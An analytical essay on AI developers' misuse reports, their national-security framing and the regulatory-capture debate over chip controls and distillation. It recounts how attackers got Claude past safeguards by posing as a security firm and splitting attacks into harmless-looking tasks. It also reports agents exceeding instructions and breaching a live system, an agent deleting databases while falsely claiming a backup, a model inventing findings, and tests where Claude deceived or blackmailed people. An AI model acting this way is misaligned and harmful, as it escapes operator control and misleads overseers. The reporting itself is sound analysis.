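# How national-security framing of AI misuse reports shapes developers' policy positions

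## What misuse reports are and how they reach lawmakers

A misuse report, which developers also call a threat report or threat disclosure, is an AI developer's public account of people or organisations using its models to do harm. Together, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have published a steady series of these reports since 2024, covering misuse by actors that include state intelligence services, criminal groups, spyware vendors and rival AI laboratories. The same companies cite the same threats when they ask governments, especially the US government, for limits on selling AI chips abroad, rules on models that anyone can download, and partnerships with security agencies.

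Lobbying of this sort relies on national-security framing, which means presenting a problem as a threat from hostile states or groups that calls for action by the state. One worry about this framing is regulatory capture, where rules come to serve the firms they govern, for instance by shutting out competitors. Another is crowding out, where attention to one problem reduces the attention, money or law that another receives. Here the other problem is alignment failure, in which a model does harm though no adversary directs it. The security framing might also help with alignment failure, by leading legislators worried about foreign spies to accept pre-release testing, which means examining a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before it becomes available. Such testing can look for both kinds of danger.

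### Misuse, alignment failure and a case in between

In misuse, a person intends harm and a model helps them cause it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to steal data from organisations and demand ransoms, some of them over $500,000. Anthropic put the number of targets at 17 or more in one month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The model made many of the tactical decisions, but it did so to achieve the user's goal.

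Alignment failure is harm that arises because a model pursues something that neither its developer nor its user intended, with no adversary directing it. Draft laws use the term "loss of control" for the severe form, in which people can no longer correct or stop the system. Scientific American reported one example, in which an OpenAI agent, a model that takes actions on computers by itself, combined several software flaws and entered a live system while pursuing its objective. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told the magazine that "rogue" was a fair word if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, but misleading if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals. Harm can count as alignment failure without malice in the model, and even if the humans involved were careless. In tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, Scientific American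 reported, agents in some runs exceeded their instructions even when they could have finished the task as intended, but the testers had deliberately given them internet access and had misconfigured some of the prompts.

An attack that the security firm Sysdig named JadePuffer is harder to classify. Sysdig's Michael Clark said in remarks published by CyberScoop that a person prepared the infrastructure and chose the victim, and an AI agent then carried out the ransomware attack. According to The Next Web (2026), the agent then deleted whole databases and left a comment in its code saying it had already copied the data elsewhere, but Sysdig found no sign of a copy. A later article in The Next Web (2026) reported that the agent also never saved the decryption key, so nobody could have restored the encrypted data. This is odd for an extortion attack, because victims pay to get their data back.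 JadePuffer is ordinary misuse if the operator ordered the deletions, but otherwise part of the damage came from a model going beyond what the operator wanted.

JadePuffer counts as misuse here because an adversary started the operation. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, classifies cases more finely, recording separately whether a human or an AI caused the harm and whether the outcome was intentional. It codes Anthropic's first published set of cases as caused by humans and intentional. JadePuffer might need one code for the break-in and another for the deletions.

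### How regular reporting began

Regular reporting dates from 14 February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft published companion accounts of the same five hacking groups, two with ties to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. Both companies played down their findings. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), OpenAI wrote that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber work, and promised to keep informing the public. In *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), Microsoft described attackers treating AI as one more productivity tool and reported that it had identified no significant attacks using the models it monitored.

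Misuse reports were tied to policy from the start. Microsoft used the occasion to announce principles for handling such cases, including a promise to notify other AI providers when it saw an attacker using their services. It described its safeguards as consistent with the White House's executive order on AI and presented the principles as a contribution to strengthening international law and norms.

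In May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) again reported that the company's services had not significantly increased the operators' audience. Google published a study of its Gemini assistant in January 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025) described the findings as less alarming than some headlines, since government-backed groups mostly used Gemini for common tasks such as research and writing. OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) in February 2025. It had filed its 2024 posts under "Security", but filed this one under both "Security" and "Global Affairs". The report opened with OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, a policy platform from the previous month, and the goal of "building democratic AI". Anthropic published its first report in April 2025. By August it said it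 planned to publish regularly, and in November it described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a suspected state-sponsored group.

The tone of the reports changed over the same period. In November 2025, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) wrote that adversaries had moved beyond productivity gains and were deploying new AI-enabled malware in active operations. Six months later, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a transition to "industrial-scale application" of the models. Much of this shift must reflect real change, since the models of 2026 can do far more than those of early 2024. It is difficult to tell how much from the reports alone, because the companies choose which cases to publish.

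### Anthropic's report of September 2026

The fullest report so far is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, sorted into seven harm areas. Except in one distillation case, the activity involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more powerful Fable and Mythos classes.

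| Harm area | One of the cases | What Anthropic established |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | A Russian-speaking espionage operator, active mainly against Ukrainian and European bodies | More than 20 target organisations; stolen mail from at least eight |
| Influence operations | A French advertising agency with about 70 invented news sites | At least 8,913 articles, most with little sign of real readers |
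| Surveillance | A consultant who built a phone-interception platform for Mali's intelligence service | A design covering about 25 million SIM cards; the ban did not affect the installed system |
| Scams and fraud | A China-based studio with more than 20 dating apps and AI personas posing as people | Over 4,700 personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| Biological misuse | A grant application to alter the chikungunya virus, with the work planned at a military institute | An automated filter blocked the requests; the purpose remains unknown |
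| Conventional weapons | A cell in northern Yemen that developed guidance software for rockets and missiles | One test firing, which appears to have failed |
| Distillation | Seven China-based laboratories that extracted Claude's abilities | High-confidence attribution to specific laboratories |

Attribution is a judgement about who was behind an operation, given with a stated level of confidence. Anthropic had high confidence that two linked units in Iran were associated with paramilitary domestic security bodies. It had medium confidence that a contractor with government clients ran a Chinese system for monitoring dissidents, and low confidence that the person recruiting informants against Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor rather than a state organ acting directly. It could not tie a Chinese proposal for an anti-torpedo system to any specific entity. The evidence includes account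 data, public sources, tips from outside investigators and, often, what users told the model about their own jobs. Outsiders can check some of this. For example, the company's findings on one surveillance vendor match what the journalism network Forbidden Stories published in 2023. But most of the evidence is in conversations that only Anthropic holds.

The company says AI also makes attribution harder, because a skilled attack no longer implies a well-resourced attacker. The report describes a sustained espionage operation by a group in Hunan that included two undergraduates. The group's reconnaissance extended to foreign governments, but its hands-on intrusions were concentrated on victims inside China. The company believes a freelance team in Russia, not a state body, built an autonomous attack drone. National-security framing requires a hostile state or an organised group, but the evidence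 in cases like these points only to people in a rival country whose sponsors are uncertain.

Uplift is Anthropic's word for how much more harm an actor did with AI than the same actor would have done without it. The company looks for it in speed, scale and depth. Investigators can observe only what the actor did with AI, so they estimate what would have happened without it from past experience, for instance by judging that a campaign run by one person would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. Some estimates are low, as in a bird flu case where the company judged that its older models had given mostly clerical help. It also warns that autonomy and severity are separate, since a human directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions. For influence operations, it uses the Breakout Scale, an outside six-category measure of how far content spreads beyond the accounts that first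 posted it. The company's ratings range from Category One, for a Kenyan campaign that reached no real audience, to Category Four, for Russian propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic.

### What the selection does to the evidence

Anthropic states near the top of the report that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Seventeen months earlier, in *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), it had called its cases "representative of broader patterns". A reader who compares the two reports to measure a trend is therefore comparing an illustrative sample with a collection of extreme cases.

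Anthropic's selection of extreme cases can prove that something happens but not how often, because the company does not compare the cases with the number of users or banned accounts. The biology chapter comes closest to giving a rate. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harmful use. Because the search selected institutions by nationality, it provides no evidence about dangerous biology among users elsewhere.

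Choosing the most novel cases for misuse reports makes the average case look worse than it is. The reports can also understate misuse, because they omit operators whom the company failed to notice and those who left for other models. Anthropic does not offer its service in China, Russia or Iran, so using Claude from there breaks its rules whatever the purpose. The company banned the accounts in its two toxin cases for evading this regional block, and in both cases the researchers had described their work largely as a search for medicines.

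Misuse reports leave out alignment failures. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the team's work in six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. In the third step, the team identifies who is behind the activity, and in the fourth it bans their accounts. If an AI agent did damage without anyone directing it, the team would have no one to attribute the damage to, and the incident would belong in another document, such as a safety assessment or an incident review. This division of labour is sensible inside a company, but a legislator who learns about AI risk mainly from misuse reports will find in them only risks that involve an adversary.

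### Where a report becomes a policy argument

In the biology chapter of its September report, Anthropic argues that laboratory evaluations can measure what a model is able to do but cannot show that anyone would use that ability to make a weapon. The chapter's five case studies are meant to help fill this gap. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times it was "an incredibly nuanced situation," according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

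The company bases its recommendations mainly on that uncertainty. The same experiment may lead to a vaccine or a weapon, so a classifier, an automated filter that reads requests, cannot determine the user's purpose from the text. In the toxin cases, the filter let the work proceed largely unimpeded, as its designers intended, because they had built it to keep novices away from known weapons. The company concludes that "the only safe way" to offer frontier biological capabilities is through trusted-access programmes, in which a provider checks who users are and where they work before giving them the full model. It also favours data retention, in which providers keep conversation records long enough to spot misuse. The operators of the platform behind the chikungunya application had hidden its content by using a service that stores none. The chapter ends by claiming that AI providers will continue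 to see threats that governments and intergovernmental bodies do not, and that this early insight creates an opportunity for policy action and, in extreme cases, law enforcement.

The first part of this argument holds up well. If requests do not reveal intent, a provider needs other information about the person making them. But the five cases do not justify the word "only", since the company does not weigh trusted access against alternatives such as a public licence for users of dangerous biological tools. Its own evidence also suggests that one provider's checks would achieve little alone. In the chikungunya case, the operator was back within days of the bans, and when Claude would refuse a prompt, the platform's software sent it to more permissive models from other developers. The natural remedy is a rule that binds every provider. Anthropic does not ask for one in the chapter, and says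 only that it is encouraged by similar steps at other companies.

Evidence supports the claim about visibility. One researcher drafting progress reports for a national programme told Claude to keep the identity of the toxins vague, which revealed to an American company what the reports would conceal. But a government that relies on what the companies see would be depending on them for the facts it would use to regulate them.

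### From report to law

Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities in many of its cases, which helps police and security agencies act against particular people. Companies use other channels to influence law. The most private is the briefing, in which company staff describe cases to officials, legislators or their aides, usually without a public record. Companies also write to committees about incidents or with requests, and either side may release the letter. In testimony, a company representative speaks at a hearing where members can challenge the claims. Consultation responses answer a government's call for comment on a planned rule or strategy, and often contain a company's longest list of requests. Some companies also circulate draft bills with the wording they want enacted. US law requires quarterly lobbying disclosures, which show how much a company spent and which bills and agencies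 were involved, but not the position it took.

A policy filing is any document that a company submits to government, such as a consultation response, testimony, a letter or a lobbying disclosure. Filings are the best evidence of what developers ask for, but weaker evidence of what persuaded anyone, because the briefings that preceded them mostly left no written record.

Export controls are government limits on selling goods or technology abroad. In AI, they apply mainly to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The reasoning is that a country short of chips can train and run fewer powerful models.

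Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so its developer cannot cut off a user who runs a private copy. Klein said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that Anthropic had seen actors move to open-source models once its safeguards or enforcement created too much friction.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and it is a common and legitimate way to build a smaller model cheaply. Developers call it illicit when someone does it covertly, at scale and without permission. Anthropic groups it with espionage and biological misuse because, it argues, Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a copy. With this argument, Anthropic makes a grievance against competitors into a security matter.

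## The developers' case that hostile states are the main danger

Anthropic's complaint about distillation is part of a larger argument that AI policy should be based on the danger from hostile states. The argument has four steps. Frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, give military and intelligence power to whoever controls them. Authoritarian governments already use AI against their own citizens and other countries. Those governments need large amounts of computing power, or "compute", to build better models, and democracies control most of the supply. The United States and its allies should therefore restrict that supply now, while they are ahead.

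### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

The fullest statement of this view is Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, released on 14 May 2026. It appeared during Donald Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

The paper describes a contest between the US and China on four fronts: intelligence (which country develops the most capable models), domestic adoption (which puts AI to best use in its own companies and public bodies), global distribution (whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on), and resilience (staying politically stable while AI changes the economy). Anthropic ranks intelligence highest because it expects capability to drive adoption and sales abroad. It mostly sets resilience aside.

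In the first scenario, the US government tightens its controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. When American labs release a much stronger model that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the US government does nothing or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China puts them to use faster than its rivals, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries.

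The second scenario is close to a continuation of the present, since Anthropic estimated in the same paper that American models were at least several months ahead. The company says the task is largely to avoid squandering an advantage. That advantage was already large in chips but small in models, and the first scenario requires the lead in models to grow a good deal. Anthropic writes only that it "may be possible to lock in" such a lead, and it does not show how it derives a number of months from a gap in computing power.

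The paper recommends action in three areas:

- Close the loopholes in export controls. This means stopping chip smuggling, cutting off Chinese access to controlled chips in foreign data centres, tightening controls on chipmaking equipment and giving enforcement agencies more money.
- Restrict Chinese access to American models. Governments would punish distillation, perhaps clarify in law that it is illegal, and help American labs share intelligence about it with each other and with the state.
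- Promote American AI abroad, by continuing the Trump administration's efforts to have other countries adopt American hardware and models.

The paper makes no separate recommendation on domestic adoption or resilience, and none of its recommendations deals with alignment failure. It discusses safety mainly through the record of Chinese labs (only three of 13 had published any safety evaluations as of 2025) and the argument that a clear lead would leave more time for caution.

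### Military and intelligence power

Anthropic's best evidence for the first step is the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software flaws and combine them into attacks by itself. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. It expects other military abilities to spread as quickly, so that a government whose model becomes better at targeting or at coordinating drones could field the improvement "in weeks, not years".

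Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He expects AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation. To illustrate, he imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with ten million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and so on. A nation three years behind, he argues, could be in the position of medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War.

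Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the timeline of weeks. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he draws on his research into more than ten general-purpose technologies, all of which took a long time to spread through economies and armed forces. Electricity took decades to transform militaries, mostly through communication, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons. Ding traces the claim about weeks to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where development cycles have become very short, and he thinks people have overrated AI's role in that war's drones.

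The natural reply is that AI, unlike electricity, can do some of the work of adoption itself. One reader made a version of this point, calling Ding dismissive of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Ding does consider the possibility, but he cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up what the models had produced. He argues that if three people had to reorganise their work that much, an army will need far longer.

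Ding's objection is convincing for armies as a whole, which have to buy equipment, retrain people and change their plans, but it is much weaker for hacking. An intelligence service can run a new model on computers it already has, against targets it has already chosen, and the Firefox case suggests that a large organisation can get results within weeks. Ding partly accepts this, allowing that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might give the state early access to whatever such a model finds, although he considers it unclear whom the rules cover. He also doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders, and the Firefox case was itself one of defence. So the first step holds best for cyber operations and espionage, which are also where the companies' misuse reports have the most evidence.

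### What authoritarian governments already do

For the second step, Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring. It adds that China's armed forces are buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that better models would make this worse. Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and those people are sometimes unwilling to be as cruel as the orders require. He argues that autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would remove that limit.

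One objection is that repression at home does not make a state dangerous to others. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the relevant question is whether a country is aggressive, and that "authoritarian" describes only how it treats its own people. The essay quotes Amodei's concession that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. Anthropic can answer that China has hacked foreign governments and companies, which is a form of aggression. It can also say that a government with no plans for conquest today might form some if it had an unbeatable army. That is a reason for caution about any state with such an army, including a democratic one. Amodei accepts this in the January essay, where he lists democracies second among the actors who might abuse AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies.

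Another objection is that Chinese infrastructure should not increase repression by governments that have not already embraced it. Ding quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who hold this view and compare the fear of exported authoritarianism to the old hope that the internet would democratise China, Russia and Iran. Their view is compatible with Anthropic's evidence, which concerns autocrats who were already in power. The exports probably make existing dictatorships harder to resist, but the second scenario goes further, with authoritarian regimes shaping the rules for everyone.

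Xinjiang is also an awkward example for the policy Anthropic draws from it. Chinese agencies built that system long before today's frontier models, and a government can repress its citizens with a model that is two years out of date. A lead of 12 to 24 months would protect other countries' armies and networks better than people in China. Those people would benefit only if a shortage of chips limited how many copies of a model the state could run. Anthropic does make this point about compute in general.

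### Computing power as the input to withhold

Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told a Senate hearing in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic credits Chinese labs with excellent researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, which no foreign government can take away. Advanced chips are easier to control because they depend on a fairly small group of companies in the US, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. China lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it cannot yet mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

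Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that, with stronger restrictions, the US would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The percentages compare the two companies' output, which differs from the compute available to each country because Chinese labs can use many chips that Huawei did not make.

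If compute matters this much, it is puzzling that Chinese models are only months behind. Anthropic's explanation is that the labs cheat by smuggling chips, renting them in South-East Asia, where the law did not apply at the time, and distilling American models. The evidence of smuggling is substantial. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. But the explanation also makes the theory hard to disprove, because any small gap can count as proof of more cheating. Some observers argue instead that scarcity pushes Chinese labs to find more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that finding such methods takes many experiments, and therefore a lot of compute. Seeing whether the gap in models widens once the loopholes close would help settle the matter. The US Commerce Department closed the loophole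 on renting chips abroad in November 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published the following month.

The most common objection is that export controls speed up China's own chip industry. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls have held back Chinese production of advanced chips in the near term but strengthened Beijing's long-standing push to make chips at home. Demand has shifted toward Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI processor revenue to rise by at least 60% in 2026, on orders from firms such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Morgan Stanley data in The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs* show chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese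 firm, outperforming Nvidia's H20.

Anthropic answers that Beijing launched its large chip programmes years before the controls, so it would be spending the money anyway. That is true of the subsidies, but the controls may also have pushed customers towards Chinese chips, since Alibaba might well have kept buying from Nvidia if it could. The better answer is about quantities. The H20 is a weak standard of comparison because Nvidia sells it to comply with export limits. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the processing power of Nvidia's H200 at more than six times the H20's.

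Epoch AI, a research organisation, has made the most detailed estimate of Huawei's prospects. It estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 will be equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that began shipping in 2022, against 23 million for Nvidia. Memory is the main constraint. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times the domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

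So controls seem unlikely to backfire before 2028, the year Anthropic cares most about. After that, the growth of Chinese chipmaking matters more. Rhodium Group estimates that robust enforcement would double the gap in available compute in 2027, from six times to 12 times. For 2030 it models two policies and two rates of growth in Chinese chip production:

| American compute as a multiple of Chinese compute, 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
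|---|---|---|
| The US enforces strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |
| The US lets Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |

The table allows a rough test of the objection. Suppose the worst case for strict controls, in which the critics are entirely right that strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly and lenient ones keep it slow. The US would then have five times China's compute in 2030 under either policy, but its lead in 2027 would be larger under strict controls. However, the estimates stop at 2030, and later controls could not restrict a China with its own supply chain.

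### Why act now

The last step therefore depends on when AI becomes decisive, as Ding himself points out. If the main effects on national power are ten or more years away, an independent Chinese chip industry is a major drawback to accept for a temporary lead, but it hardly matters if they are two years away. He is sceptical of the shorter estimate because Amodei was already warning in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and the date has since moved to 2028.

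Missing a forecast by a year or two does little to refute it, though, when progress has been as fast as in 2026. Rhodium Group describes full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, as not yet possible but perhaps close. Nobody knows whether reaching it would give the leader a decisive advantage or bring gains that rivals could match over time. Anthropic's urgency makes most sense if the advantage would be decisive.

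Acting now also has a diplomatic drawback. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained that it recommended tougher measures instead of dialogue. Ding expects tighter chip controls to undermine cooperation on safety, especially if governments later want to verify agreements using features built into the chips. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts and says they will go best when the US has a large lead, but it gives no example of talks that succeeded this way.

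In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks "an aggressively adversarial framing" is unlikely to lead to good outcomes. A government could instead justify the same restrictions as ordinary caution about a dangerous technology.

### How Amodei ranks the dangers

Amodei ranked his concerns about AI in a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, during a dispute over open-weight models. His primary concern was that authoritarian governments would build more powerful AI than the US and use it for permanent military superiority or very deep repression of their own people. His secondary concern was that people would misuse models for cyber or biological attacks and that the models might have "serious alignment problems". He also supported chip controls, action against distillation and mandatory safety testing. Amodei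 wrote that he had laid out these concerns in *The Adolescence of Technology* and had held these positions for many years.

The January essay only partly supports this. Its five groups of dangers are, in order, "autonomy risks" (its term for alignment failure), misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption and indirect effects. Amodei writes that the seizure of power deserves more worry than destruction by individuals or small groups, "likely substantially more so", which matches the July ranking. But he makes no such comparison between authoritarian power and autonomy risks. He gives alignment failure its own chapter, which describes experiments in which Claude deceived or blackmailed people and sets out four kinds of defence, from better training to legislation. He rejects the idea that disaster is inevitable, but calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable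 probability".

By July, alignment failure had gone from a group of its own to half of a secondary concern, and the threat from democracies and AI companies was gone. This is surely due in part to length, since the essay is very long and the statement is a short reply to critics. It is also due in part to the heading. Amodei introduced the July list as his most serious "national security concerns", and a list under that heading will tend to put foreign governments first. The change doesn't prove that he had come to worry less about alignment, but it does show how the security framing can change the apparent order of dangers even when the author's views stay roughly the same. A legislator who read only the July statement would get a different impression from one who had read the essay.

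The emphasis changed again within two months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, Amodei lists loss of control first among AI's risks, though the order means little by itself. He also makes a new request, that developers slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He still cites hostile states as a reason to build the technology at all, arguing that holding back completely would leave it to authoritarian powers. In November he followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists among them a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

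### OpenAI's version

OpenAI has a similar view of the world but asks for different policies. On 26 May 2026, 12 days after Anthropic's paper, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress. Lehane (2026) calls frontier AI systems "strategic assets" that shape the balance of global power, and warns that the American lead "cannot be taken for granted". He asks Congress for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff with which the US government could run the best models itself. The letter does not mention China or ask for export controls. It cites unnamed adversaries as a reason to build and adopt AI.

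Lehane compares the idea to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the oil that the US stores in case supply is disrupted. His example of success is Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 model for national security research when it became available because the lab already had a suitable supercomputer. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that chips, unlike oil, become outdated. Epoch AI reports Nvidia's claim that its newest design delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous one, so a reserve of chips would lose much of its value within a few years. Lehane acknowledges differences and asks for capacity that the government can refresh. That would be more like a permanent programme of purchases than a reserve, and the government would be buying from an industry in which OpenAI is a leading supplier of models.

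The two companies' positions are compatible. Anthropic also wants to promote American AI abroad, and a government could restrict chip sales to China while buying more for itself. But OpenAI's request depends less on the disputed premises, because the government would need computers to run defensive models even if China caught up. Lehane writes that the American lead will matter only if the country can put AI to use, which is closer to Ding's view of how technology changes national power than to Anthropic's. Like the May paper, the letter includes no request about alignment failure, although one of its proposals is for the government to run the most powerful models available in its most sensitive work.

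## The charge that misuse reports serve the companies that publish them

Several policies that developers defend on security grounds would also help their businesses. Chip controls and penalties for distillation would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and OpenAI could expect to supply models for the computers it wants the government to buy. Critics therefore suspect that misuse reports are a tool of regulatory capture.

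The charge could be true even if nobody lies. The developer chooses which cases to publish and how to describe them. Legislators want concrete examples and have no way to check the ones they get. They then consider rules on testing, monitoring and intelligence sharing, which a large company with a closed model already does. A start-up would have to hire people for this work, and the publisher of an open-weight model could not monitor private copies. Even a failure of the company's own safeguards can help it, because customers may take spies' interest in the model as a sign that it is worth buying.

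Critics often conflate three claims: that the reports are inaccurate, that they are accurate but selective, and that companies use accurate reports for commercial ends. The claims need different evidence, and one can be true of a report without the others. Anthropic's account of a Chinese espionage campaign, published on 13 November 2025, provoked the sharpest dispute and is a test case for all three.

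### The November 2025 espionage report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They built a framework that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude, each of which received only a harmless-looking part. They also told the model that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. Claude then mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. A handful of the intrusions succeeded, and VentureBeat put the number at four.

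Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, judging from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. People stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points per campaign, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack or to decide which data to take. In one case, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, later gave Congress a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human manager (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026, record of a hearing on 17 December 2025).

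The model also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check all of its output, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and attributed the campaign with high confidence to the Chinese state's sponsorship. In November it did not explain why.

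### Murphy, LeCun and Sacks

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, responded, "Guys wake the f up," and warned that AI would "destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority, according to Common Dreams. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun also accused these people of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*.

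LeCun made one claim about accuracy and another about motive, and offered no evidence for either. He was also wrong about Murphy, who already wanted regulation and distrusted AI companies five months before Anthropic published its report. In June 2025, the senator called it a "fraud" for companies to argue that regulation would make the US lose a race with China (Axios, 2025). Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, quotes him dismissing the industry's talk of ethical AI as "whitewash".

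The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* sets LeCun's words beside a similar accusation from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. But Sacks made his accusation on 14 October, a month before the espionage report, in reply to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, as Pietsch (2025) shows in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He complained that Anthropic had caused a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei also rejected the charge, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Sacks was still making it in August 2026, after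 leaving the post, according to Fortune (2026). His charge concerns Anthropic's lobbying as a whole and gives no reason to doubt any particular misuse report.

### What outsiders could check

Security researchers criticized Anthropic more specifically for publishing no indicators of compromise and for not naming the open-source hacking tools that the attackers used. Reports on hacking campaigns usually include these indicators, which are traces such as domain names, internet addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Defenders search their networks for them to learn whether the same attacker has been there. A researcher writing as djnn, quoted by The Stack, said that the paper "smells like bullshit" and that little of its information was verifiable. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender made the same objection more politely in the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies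 used its tech to automate cyber attacks*.

Anthropic could probably have published more. The Stack points to a report that the security firm Volexity published five weeks earlier on another group with suspected links to China. Volexity included technical indicators and explained why it believed the group was using language models. It found no single clue conclusive and based its judgment on the combination of the group's nonsensical decisions, its pace and the variety of its campaigns. Anthropic may have had reasons to hold back. Attackers who learn what gave them away will change it, and a campaign run with common tools leaves few distinctive files to identify it by. Graham testified that the company had shared indicators privately with partners, including other frontier labs. Those labs could check part of the account, but none appears to have published what it found.

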